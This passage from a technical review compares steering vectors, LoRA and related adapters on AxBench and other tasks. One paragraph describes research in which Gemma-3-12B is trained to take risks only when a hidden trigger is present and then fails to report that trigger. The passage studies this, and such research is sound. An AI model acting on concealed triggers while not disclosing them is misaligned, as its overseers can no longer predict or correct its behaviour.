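Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the lists are about equally hard, so the vector's drop at the later layer comes from the layer itself. LoRA edits the same four layers whichever list it is trained on, and its scores on the two lists are nearly the same: 0.798 and 0.793 for the 2B model, and 0.631 and 0.633 for the 9B model.

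Part of the drop could still come from tuning, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned their Gemma-2 vectors at layers 7, 9 and 10 of the 2B model and layers 16, 20 and 24 of the 9B model, then reused the best settings at the late layers. But the score for the difference in means, which has no training settings, also falls, from 0.297 to 0.178 on the 2B model and from 0.322 to 0.158 on the 9B model.

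The number of layers that remain after the edit may explain this. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and multiplies it by the vocabulary matrix. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a vector added there changes each word's score by an amount that is the same at every position. If "casino" gains 3 points, its odds rise about 20-fold relative to a word whose score is unchanged, whether or not a noun fits the sentence. A vector added halfway through the model passes through many more layers, which combine it with the rest of the context. The same vector can then lead the model to write "jackpot" in one sentence and "the odds are against House Tully" in another.

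Attention is another reason to edit at earlier layers. A token's activation can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers that follow, so an edit made after the last layer to the first prompt token's activation has no effect on the answer.

An edit can probably also come too early, before the model has combined individual words into topics. The later layers then have more opportunity to overwrite it. AxBench does not test this, because the earliest layer it uses is more than a third of the way through the model.

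For Gemma-3, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors at every fourth layer from 14 to 38 and found that scores differed drastically between layers. They used layer 22 of the 12B model, which has 48 layers, and layer 24 of the 27B model, which has 62, although layer 24 is missing from the printed list of layers searched. They searched with only three concepts: online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal cases. Other concepts may have a different best layer, but the four best-scoring choices across Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 are all between 38 and 48% of the way through the model.

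Editing several layers is an alternative to finding one good layer. When Adila and colleagues used ReFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, a rank-4 version at four layers won 9.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, and a rank-16 version at every layer won 11.0%. The standard errors are about 0.5 points, so the gain is probably real, but it could come from either the higher rank or the extra layers. In the same experiment, doubling LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 lowered its win rate from 10.5% to 9.6%.

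### Editing after the whole block

A layer, also called a block, can be edited before the feed-forward network, directly after it, or after the model has added the network's output to the residual stream. Adila and colleagues argue for the last position, called post-block. They start from what fine-tuning can change and ask which edits could produce the same change.

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the feed-forward network computes

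*W*ₔ*m*, with *m* = φ(*W*₉*h*) ⊙ *W*ᵤ*h*,

where φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fine-tuning can change all three matrices. Small changes to *W*₉ and *W*ᵤ alter *m*, and an edit to *h* before the network alters *m* in a similar way. But a change to *W*ₔ adds a further term, Δ*W*ₔ*m*, and an edit before the network has no matching term. An edit after the network can supply it.

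An edit directly after the feed-forward network, however, can read only that network's output, not what attention added or what the residual stream already held. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues measured the feed-forward output at 40 to 70% of the size of the whole block's output. A post-block edit reads the complete stream and can in principle turn the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model's.

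This advantage applies only to edits that depend on the input. A steering vector is the same for every input, so adding it just before or just after the feed-forward output joins the residual stream gives the same sum.

The post-block position also has a drawback: the model has already added the feed-forward output to the stream, so a linear edit can no longer treat the two separately. Suppose the stream holds a single number *x*, and the feed-forward network outputs *x* when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The block turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. Fine-tuning could double the network's output, which would turn 2 into 6 and still leave −2 unchanged. A post-block edit that multiplies the sum by 1.5 also turns 2 into 6, but it turns −2 into −3.

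Adila and colleagues therefore also trained a LoRA and a post-block adapter together, forcing them to write to perpendicular directions. The combination beat a rank-16 LoRA in five of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points. It tied one and lost three, one of them by 5 points.

The post-block adapter was tested on six tasks in reasoning, mathematics and list operations. The table shows average accuracy in percentage points relative to full fine-tuning. All three methods have rank 8.

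| Model | Post-block adapter | LoRA | ReFT at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

The adapter scored within a point of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters and outperformed the adapter only on Qwen.

These results are stronger evidence for the adapter than for its position. ReFT also edits the residual stream after the block, so its much lower scores must have another cause, such as its requirement that the directions be perpendicular. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of the position from that of editing every layer.

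LoFiT trains fixed vectors inside selected attention heads, a different position from that of a post-block adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT fell 9.2 points short of full fine-tuning, while a rank-1 post-block adapter fell 0.9 short. Most of that gap comes from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, where LoFiT scored 48.7%. That is no better than guessing, so it looks more like failed training than a limit of the position.

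### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

An intervention can act on the prompt, the answer or both. The model processes the whole prompt before generating the answer, and at each layer it stores the vectors that attention will need later. Intervening only on the prompt changes these stored vectors, which can affect every token of the answer, but applies no further edits during generation. Intervening only on the answer leaves the processing of the prompt unchanged but affects every new token, including those where the concept does not belong.

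Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on all tokens, then switched them off either while the model read the input or while it wrote the answer. The six tasks were answering in French, as a pirate or in bullet points, returning the last word of the input, repeating the input if a condition held, and solving school maths problems. Across 18 models, a LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was on only for the input, and 12% when it was on only for the answer. In about a quarter of the runs with a sizeable gain, the input-only LoRA did better than one left on throughout.

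This division of the phases favours the input-only LoRA. The model predicts the first word of its answer while processing the last prompt token, so that prediction falls in the input phase. An input-only LoRA can therefore start the answer in French, and the model will usually finish a sentence in the language it started in. An answer-only LoRA switches on after the model has already produced an English first word.

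The pattern reversed in some models. For the pirate persona, the versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning kept 76% and 81% of the gain with the answer-only LoRA, and almost none with the input-only one. In their saved answers, the input-only LoRA set the first word, but the model then went back to its usual style. The answer-only LoRA brought in the persona within a sentence.

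The test also gives little evidence about interventions trained for one phase. These LoRAs were trained to act on all tokens, and a LoRA trained to act only on answer tokens might have a larger effect there. The tasks did not include making a concept, such as roulette, recur throughout a long answer on another subject. One mention of roulette raises the chance of another less than a French sentence raises the chance of more French.

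LoReFT's results suggest that editing only prompt tokens can work for such concepts, at least when answers are short. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT edits ten prompt tokens and scores at least as well as a vector added to every token. It scores low on Gemma-3, where answers are up to six times as long, so it may work less well for longer answers, although the tuning problems may explain those scores instead.

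A developer could also restrict a steering vector to the prompt tokens. The vector would probably have to be trained that way, because one trained to be added at every token may be too weak when added only to the prompt. A prompt-only vector might also avoid some of the accuracy loss on general questions that Bao and colleagues measured with vectors acting on every token.

### What to try first

For a single concept, the best starting point is a steering vector trained with sampled factors and added to every token at one layer, about 40 to 50% of the way through the model. It scored highest of the three trained forms on Gemma-3 and on the layer-20 concepts of Gemma-2-9B. At layer 10 of the 2B model, it trailed the best rank-4 form by only 0.042.

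If the results are poor, the layer is the first thing to change. Moving the vector from a middle layer to a late one lowered scores by 0.15 to 0.27 in AxBench, while the studies that varied rank found no consistent benefit from changing it. RePS takes five to eight minutes to train each vector, so trying four or five layers on a few representative concepts takes less than an hour per concept.

If the vector makes the model express the concept but damages the rest of the answer, the developer can retrain it to apply only to the prompt tokens, and test it on answers as long as those it will steer. A higher rank is worth trying when the behaviour requires different actions at different points, as translation and arithmetic do, or when the model is as small as Gemma-2-2B. The developer then needs to search for the learning rate again and include lower values.

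## How much of a LoRA a constant vector can replace

Steering vectors have matched or beaten LoRA in several comparisons, even though only LoRA can vary what it adds from token to token. Trained LoRAs may therefore make little use of this ability. If so, a few constant vectors could replace much of what a LoRA does. This would also suggest that training mostly activates abilities the model already has, because a constant vector carries no information about the input.

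### From a weight update to an activation shift

Adila and colleagues' comparison of edits before and after the feed-forward network rests on a formula for when shifting an activation has the same effect as changing the weights. Write *g* = *W*₉*h* and *u* = *W*ᵤ*h* for the network's two branches, so that *m* = φ(*g*) ⊙ *u*. If these change by small amounts Δ*g* and Δ*u*, the product rule from calculus gives

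Δ*m* ≈ φ′(*g*) ⊙ *u* ⊙ Δ*g* + φ(*g*) ⊙ Δ*u*,

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Fine-tuning the two matrices produces Δ*g* = Δ*W*₉*h* and Δ*u* = Δ*W*ᵤ*h*. Adding a shift δ to the network's input produces Δ*g* = *W*₉δ and Δ*u* = *W*ᵤδ. The shift therefore has the same effect as the weight changes if it satisfies both

*W*₉δ = Δ*W*₉*h* and *W*ᵤδ = Δ*W*ᵤ*h*.

The remaining term, Δ*W*ₔ*m*, still needs an edit after the network.

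This relation is first-order, so it leaves out products of two changes. Suppose φ returns its input unchanged, and one entry has *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, so that *m* = 6. If both *g* and *u* rise by 0.1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.5, and the true increase is 0.51. If both rise by 2, it predicts 10, but the true increase is 14. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may fail for large changes, and steering towards a concept often requires a change about as large as the activation itself.

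The two conditions also contain *h*, so a shift that works for a token in a love poem will generally not work for one in a tax form. The relation shows that a small weight update acts like some shift on each token, but experiments are needed to find out whether the shift is nearly the same for all tokens.

In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper computed the exact shifts in real models by subtracting the base model's activations from those of a fully fine-tuned one. The shifts lay close to a low-dimensional subspace but were hard to predict from *h*. When the best linear prediction replaced the exact shifts, the steered model's output probabilities often differed more from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's did. Full fine-tuning, at least, seems to produce shifts that vary with the input in a complicated way. These results don't show how much of that variation affects the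 answers.

### Splitting a LoRA's output in two

Gröger and colleagues tested this directly. If *z* is the input to a matrix with a LoRA attached, the LoRA adds Δ*Wz* to the matrix's output. Let μ be the average of *z* over many prompts. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

Δ*Wz* = Δ*W*μ + Δ*W*(*z* − μ).

The first term, the shared component, is the same for every input. The second is the input-specific component, which averages to zero.

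In a small example, a rank-1 LoRA adds (*a*·*z*)*c* for each input *z*. The two inputs are (4, 2) and (4, −2), and their average μ is (4, 0). The table shows two choices of *a*.

| *a* | Added for (4, 2) | Added for (4, −2) | Shared component | Input-specific component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 5*c* | 3*c* | 4*c* | +*c* and −*c* |
| (0, 1) | 2*c* | −2*c* | 0 | +2*c* and −2*c* |

If *c* has length 1, the average squared length of what the first LoRA adds is (25 + 9)/2 = 17, and the shared component accounts for 16 of that, or 94%. What this LoRA adds is nearly constant because it depends on the first number, which is 4 in both inputs. The second LoRA has no shared component.

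In trained LoRAs, the shared component held 89% of the squared length on average. This figure is less informative than it looks, because real activations also have a large component in common, and even a LoRA with random weights moves different inputs in similar directions. On question-answering and classification tasks, the random LoRA's changes to the residual stream had an average cosine of 0.84 with their mean, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs. A better test is to run the model with only one of the two components and measure its performance.

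### Keeping or removing the shared component

Gröger and colleagues ran this test on rank-8 LoRAs, using the same 18 models and 17 tasks as in their comparison of ranks. The models have 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the LoRAs on the tasks, such as classifying news articles, choosing the right legal holding and answering graduate-level science questions, and on nine behaviours of three kinds:

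- Four traits apply to every answer: writing in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points.
- Three transformations apply a familiar rule to the input: repeating it, returning its last word, or repeating it only if a condition holds.
- Two maps follow an arbitrary rule that the model can learn only from the training data. One is a cipher for the input's first letter, and the other is a table that assigns a word to each first letter.

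They then either replaced the LoRA's output at every matrix and token with the shared component, or subtracted the shared component from it. The table gives the percentage of the LoRA's gain over the base model that each version kept. For example, if the base model scores 60% and the LoRA 80%, a version that scores 77% keeps 85% of the gain.

| Benchmarks | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
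|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

The two figures for the tasks add up to 146%, which is possible because either component alone can be enough to correct the same answer. A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer ranks first. Suppose the right answer starts 1 point behind the best wrong one, and the LoRA gives it 3 points, 1.8 from the shared component and 1.2 from the other. Either component alone puts the right answer first, so each keeps the whole gain in score.

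The figures also depend on which tokens are averaged. In the table, μ comes from the last token of each prompt, but the test subtracts the resulting vector at every token, including earlier ones, where the average is different. When Gröger and colleagues used separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, the LoRA without the shared component kept 84% of its gain on the tasks, instead of 61%. With a single average over the whole prompt, the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain, and the LoRA without it kept 93%.

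A constant vector at each matrix is enough for most of the gain on these tasks, but it is not clear that the LoRA depends on it. The evidence that the LoRA depends on its shared component is stronger for the traits, where removing that component eliminates two thirds of the gain.

The results also varied by task. The shared component kept 99% of the gain on DBpedia, where the model names the topic of an article, but only 66% on HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Mistral-7B was the only model that did slightly better with the shared component removed (78%) than with the shared component alone (75%).

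A LoRA reduced to its shared component is not quite a steering vector. It adds one constant vector to the output of each adapted matrix, and most of these constants act inside a layer, as trained biases do, so their effect on the residual stream can vary with the input. In a related result, Gröger and colleagues proved that no change to the attention weights or biases in a standard layer can have the same effect as adding one nonzero vector to the layer's output for every input.

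### The shift adapter

To test truly constant vectors, Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter, which is a steering vector at every layer. After each layer, the adapter adds that layer's vector to the residual stream, using the same vector for every input and token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has 28 vectors of 1,536 numbers, or 43,008 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for the rank-8 LoRA.

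The table compares the two on the 17 tasks, averaged over the 18 models, and on the 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 17 tasks (base model: 0.620) | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| AxBench steering score | 0.867 | 0.914 |
| AxBench concept score | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| AxBench instruction score | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| AxBench fluency score | 1.12 | 1.14 |
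| AxBench concept detection | 0.571 | 0.686 |

The difference between the two methods across the tasks is well within the margin of error, and no single task differed by more than 0.012. The methods also improved on largely the same questions. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method also got 82% right, compared with 51% if the overlap were random. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as often.

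The comparison reflects both what each method can represent and how well it trains. Full fine-tuning can represent any LoRA but scored only 0.718, so its lower score must come from training. All three methods trained briefly, with 500 steps for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and a larger adapter might do comparatively better with more data.

Constants did less well in the experiments of Adila and colleagues, who trained one vector per layer on the six tasks they had used for the post-block adapter. The vectors scored an average of 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points below a rank-8 LoRA, depending on the model. On the two maths tests, they scored 0.5 to 4.8 points below LoRA with all four models. One of these tests, AQuA, was also among the 17 tasks of Gröger and colleagues, whose shift adapter scored slightly higher than LoRA on it. On the list task, the vectors scored 65.3% with Qwen3-4B against LoRA's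 78.0%, but they beat LoRA with both 1-billion-parameter models. Constants come close to LoRA in both studies, but whether they fully match it may depend on the training set-up and the choice of tasks.

On the AxBench concepts, the shift adapter reached about 95% of LoRA's steering score. The gap of 0.047 is small but larger than the margin of error. Most of it comes from the instruction score, so the shift adapter's outputs expressed the concept almost as well as LoRA's but stayed on topic less often. This may be because a constant vector is added at the same strength even where the concept does not fit, but the experiment did not test that.

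These scores come from Gröger and colleagues' own version of the benchmark, which uses 64-token answers and different test instructions, so they are comparable with each other but not with the AxBench scores in earlier sections. To measure concept detection, Gröger and colleagues used each adapter's effect on the activations as a probe. LoRA was clearly better at detection, so a method that matches LoRA at producing a concept may not match it at recognising one.

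### How one vector can have different effects

The most surprising result is that the shared component alone kept 92% of the gain on the three transformation behaviours, even though returning the last word, for example, requires a different answer for every input. The frozen layers can already use attention to find and copy the last word, so the vector only has to put the model in a state where this happens and does not need to contain the word itself.

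Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this a year earlier, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In out-of-context reasoning, a model acts on conclusions that its fine-tuning data imply but never state. In one task, they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345". The model could then sometimes name the city and answer other questions about it. In another task, the model learned to choose the risky option in a series of scenarios and later described itself as risk-taking.

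They attached a rank-64 LoRA to one feed-forward matrix in one layer and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA was writing along essentially one direction, although its rank allowed 64. This doesn't show that the LoRA added a constant vector, because the amount and the sign could still vary from token to token.

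Wang and colleagues therefore also trained fixed vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. In the function task, the model had to describe a hidden formula such as 3*x* + 2 after seeing its inputs and outputs. In the city and function tasks, however, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the intervention already distinguished those tokens from the rest.

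LoRAs on every layer generalised worst on these two tasks. They almost never named the city or described the function, probably because they overfitted to the training examples. Limiting the size of an intervention can therefore help it generalise.

In a fourth task, the model had to take risks only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. A fixed vector at the last prompt token produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the vector was the same with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that the token picks up information from the trigger when there is one. The trigger stopped working when they restored the original queries at that token, which supports this explanation. Neither the vector nor LoRA got the model to report that it had such a trigger, so out-of-context reasoning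 failed in this task.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, found the same pattern in image generators. They took six models that other researchers had tuned with reinforcement learning to follow prompts better, draw legible text or produce more attractive pictures, and trained constant vectors to make the untuned models imitate the tuned ones. The vectors were the same for every prompt but differed between early and late stages of generating an image. The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the gain from the original tuning.

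Their results also suggest that the 85% for LoRA's shared component may understate what constant vectors can do. Averaging the activation changes caused by the tuning recovered much less of the gain than training the vectors did (21.5% versus 94.4% for legible text). The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the average kept 96% of their gain, so the trained vectors were not just a stronger version of the average change.

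### Rules that a constant could not learn

If a constant vector only switches on what the model can already do, it should fail wherever the model lacks the necessary information. Gröger and colleagues tested this with six rules for lists of 1 to 12 made-up words. Each rule gives one of three answers, so guessing is right a third of the time. For example, the answer under the word-count rule is the remainder when the number of words is divided by three.

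For each rule, they first trained a linear readout to predict the answer from the unadapted model's activations, trying every input position and six depths and keeping the best. They then trained a shift adapter on 10,000 lists and tested it on lists of new words. The table gives the range of accuracies across four models.

| Rule | Linear readout | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, with an arbitrary answer for each letter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
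| Number of words, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Number of words, with an arbitrary answer for each number | 0.87–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Number of letters, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Number of vowels, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Random answers | 0.33–0.35 | 0.33–0.38 |

The shift adapter learned the three rules that the readout could recover and stayed near chance on the others. Across the 24 pairs of rule and model, the adapter's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the readout's. This overstates how precisely one predicts the other, because the results fall into two clusters, one near 1 and one near chance. A rule that the model represents only partly would be a harder test.

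LoRA did somewhat better than the shift adapters on vowels. The shift adapters scored 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.36 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while LoRA scored 0.43 and 0.48 at rank 8, and 0.55 and 0.52 at rank 64. The LoRAs must have added part of a calculation that a constant vector could not draw from the base model, although even at rank 64 they were wrong almost half the time.

A readable rule can also be hard for a constant vector to learn. In a separate experiment with five models, where training sets for such rules usually had 160 examples, shift adapters did no better on the word-count rule than always giving the most common answer. If a shift adapter fails after a short training run, the information may still be in the model.

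### Adapting a model partway through pretraining

Researchers can also vary what a model knows by adapting it before its original training has finished. The Allen Institute for AI has published hundreds of intermediate versions of its OLMo-2-7B model, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Gröger and colleagues took versions from early in that training and tried to make them answer questions in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali. They trained a separate adapter for each, using the finished chat model's answers to 160 questions. A writing system counted as a success if it appeared in most of 40 new answers. The table gives the number of successes over three training runs.

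| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA, shared component only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, shared component removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

When the model had been trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded almost everywhere and the shift adapter mostly failed. Neither the LoRA's shared component nor its input-dependent component worked alone, so the LoRA relied on its ability to vary with the input. By 105 billion tokens, the shared component was nearly enough alone. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model forms the ability that a constant vector can activate between these two points, and that LoRA can add what is missing before then.

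But the early model might already have been able to write some Thai, even though the constant vector did not bring it out, if doing so required a change that depends on the input. The test cannot rule this out, because it checks only that the text is in the right script and is not too short or repetitive, not whether the answers make sense.

Results from a smaller model favour Gröger and colleagues' interpretation. With LoRA, OLMo-2-1B produced 38 or 39 of the writing systems after only 1 billion tokens of pretraining. A model with so little training is unlikely to write sensible Thai, so the LoRA probably taught it to imitate the script.

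The results were different on the 17 tasks. When OLMo-2-7B had been pretrained on 9 billion tokens, neither adapter could make it do clearly better than always giving the most common answer on 14 of them. Both adapters could do this on all 17 tasks after 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. A few hundred steps of adapter training, even with a LoRA, did not make up for missing pretraining on these tasks.

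### Does adaptation mostly use existing abilities?

Gröger and colleagues claim that the base model already has the expertise and adaptation only activates it. The small number of examples needed is good evidence for this. On new instructions, a shift adapter trained on eight examples kept 59% of the gain on traits that it reached with 80. Eight answers cannot teach a model French, for example, so a model that starts answering in French after training on them must have known the language already.

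A constant's success does not prove the claim, however, because a constant can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary pairs, which no base model could have known. The adapters stored about 200 entries, and the number they got right eventually fell as the tables grew. A rank-1 LoRA correctly answered 95% of the entries in a 500-entry table. At that size, its shared component alone kept 14% of the gain, compared with 76% for a 100-entry table. LoRAs use their input-specific component when a constant cannot hold all the new material.

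Testing on new inputs helps separate the two cases. After training on eight of the 26 keys in a lookup table, a shift adapter was right on 28% of prompts with a key from training and 0.1% of prompts with any other key. It had memorised entries, and there was nothing to generalise from. By contrast, a shift adapter trained on eight French answers can change answers to new questions.

Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for out-of-context reasoning, in which training finds a representation of the concept that the model already has. Their measurements support this only weakly. The trained vector for a function had low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate for this representation, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name. Vectors from different training runs also had low cosine similarity with each other. Many different vectors may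 have the same effect on later layers, but in that case the trained vector is not itself the model's representation of the concept.

To test the claim, researchers need a measure of what the model can already do that is independent of the adapter. If they instead inferred that an ability exists when a constant vector works and is missing when it fails, no result could contradict the claim. The linear readout is an independent measure, but it is imperfect because a model may hold information that no linear readout can recover.

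Either of two results would cast serious doubt on the claim. One is a shift adapter learning a rule and applying it to new inputs when neither a readout nor a prompt could get the answer from the base model. The other is LoRA beating constants by a wide margin on many ordinary tasks after equally careful tuning. The vowel rule and the early writing systems show that LoRA can sometimes do more, but the first is an artificial rule and the second involves an unfinished model. The maths results from Adila and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, and the margin in them was less than 5 points.

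So far, the evidence supports the claim for familiar benchmarks and for concepts the model knows. The AxBench concepts can't test it further because they come from the Gemma models, and a model that can write about gambling when asked already has the ability. A better test would be to train a constant vector on an invented concept, such as a fictional sport whose rules appear only in the training answers, and check whether the model applies those rules in situations the answers never covered.

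## Comparison with prompting, extracted vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to make a chat model write about gambling is to ask it to. Training an intervention is worthwhile only if it controls the model better than a prompt does, or in a way that a prompt cannot. It also has to outperform vectors that take less compute to obtain, such as averaged activations or directions from an already trained sparse autoencoder. When AxBench appeared in January 2025, prompting outperformed all of these methods.

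### The AxBench result

To test prompting, Wu, Arora and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini write a steering prompt for each concept, optionally with examples. The prompt had to tell the Gemma model to include the concept even when it did not fit the question. They then put this prompt before each test instruction. The table gives the steering scores.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
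|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting's average lead over LoReFT comes entirely from the 9B model, since the two methods were level on the 2B model. Going from 2B to 9B raised prompting's score by about 50% and LoReFT's by 8%, but did not raise LoRA's. A larger model is better at carrying out unusual requests, but the interventions of early 2025 gained little or nothing from this.

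Prompting did this without any tuning, whereas every vector needed its own choice of strength.

RePS reversed prompting's lead only on the 2B model, where LoRA trained with it scored 0.798 on the layer-10 concepts and LoReFT scored 0.805 on the layer-20 concepts. On the 9B model, the best RePS scores were 0.892 and 0.759, well below prompting's 1.07. Prompting also led on Gemma-3-27B, where Wu, Yu and colleagues report 1.547 for prompting and 1.269 for the RePS vector.

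### Generating an intervention from a description

Prompting also works immediately for a new concept, while these interventions need new examples and a new training run for each one. Two newer methods avoid this by each training a single network on thousands of concepts. The network can then produce an intervention for any concept described in words, including concepts it wasn't trained on.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of an intervention. The hypernetwork reads the concept's description and the model's activations and produces one steering vector, which the model adds as usual. It is nearly a second copy of the model, with 2.6 billion parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 9.2 billion for Gemma-2-9B.

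FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced, moves the activation in several small steps instead of one. At each step, a trained network *v* looks at the current activation *h*ₖ, the time *t*ₖ and the concept description *c*, and returns a direction and speed:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*T*/*N*) *v*(*h*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *c*), where *t*ₖ = *kT*/*N*.

*N* is the number of steps, normally 3, and the total time *T* sets the strength. Each step applies *v* to the current activation, so the vector it returns can change from step to step and from token to token. If *v* always returned the same vector δ, three steps with *T* = 2 would add 2δ, which is ordinary steering with a factor of 2.

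The network *v* is a single transformer layer with an extra attention component that lets each token attend to the concept description. For the 2B model it has 97.6 million parameters, about 42,000 times as many as a steering vector, but the roughly 16,000 training concepts share them, which is about 6,000 parameters per concept. Jin and colleagues trained it with language modelling on answers that contain the concept, drawing *T* at random between 0.5 and 2 so that it would work at different strengths. They also added a penalty when different concepts produced similar directions. Without this penalty, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

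The table gives scores for concepts in the training set and for new ones, with layer 20 as the site of both interventions.

| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts it was trained on but scores lower than prompting on new ones. FLAS has the best score in every column. It uses *T* = 2 for every concept, while most AxBench methods use a strength chosen separately for each concept.

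On new concepts for the 9B model, however, FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022, which is too small to count as a win. Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts and estimated, for the 2B model, that a different 100 could move the average by 0.038 in either direction. They also copied the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning prompting on their own new concepts. Their answers ran to 256 tokens, twice the AxBench limit, and longer answers tend to help prompted models. These problems are much less likely to account for the 0.253 lead on the 2B model.

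FLAS depends heavily on the number of training concepts. On the 2B model, it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and its score was still rising at 16,000.

Jin and colleagues conclude that good steering has to follow a curved path, take several steps and vary between tokens. The score rose from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two, and more than three brought no clear improvement. But each step also runs the activation through *v* again, so three steps amount to a deeper network, and the extra computation may matter more than the curvature. The experiment also used a single network to serve thousands of concepts, so its results may not apply to a vector trained for one concept.

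### The methods under one protocol

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reran 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models with the same data, judge and test instructions. It used layer 20 for methods that act at one layer, and one strength per method for all concepts. The table shows how much some of these methods raised the steering score over the unsteered model's, on 50 text concepts with English instructions.

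| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 1.180 |
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| One-sentence prompt | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.917 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.913 |
| RePS vector | 0.633 | 0.879 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.690 |
| Difference in means | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.074 | 0.079 |

FLAS drops from first place to below prompting. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000, so this result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that FLAS needs thousands of concepts to perform well. The 2B column also puts RePS, HyperSteer and FLAS at a disadvantage, because layer 20 is 77% of the way through that model and vectors do worse at late layers.

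Only A-PSR beats the written prompt on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte developed it in 2026 to imitate prompting. It uses a steering prompt to train a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token. Its best factors were 2 and 2.5, so it may beat the prompt by exaggerating the prompt's effect. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score more than the prompt did (1.41 compared with 1.08), but it also lowered the instruction score more (0.20 compared with 0.04).

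Yang and colleagues then added up 11 kinds of side effect, including losses in general knowledge and mathematics. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also did more damage. An activation method may still suit a developer who wants the concept to be unmissable and accepts the extra damage, because a prompt has no strength setting to adjust.

### Trained and extracted vectors

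Trained vectors clearly outperform extracted ones. Gröger and colleagues compared their shift adapter, which trains one vector per layer, with three kinds of extracted vector. These were the difference in means, the main direction of variation among such differences, and a vector taken from a model that has just read worked examples of the task. They used 200 instructions to choose the strength of the extracted vectors and 800 others to test every method, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained vectors reached an average adherence of 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best extracted ones.

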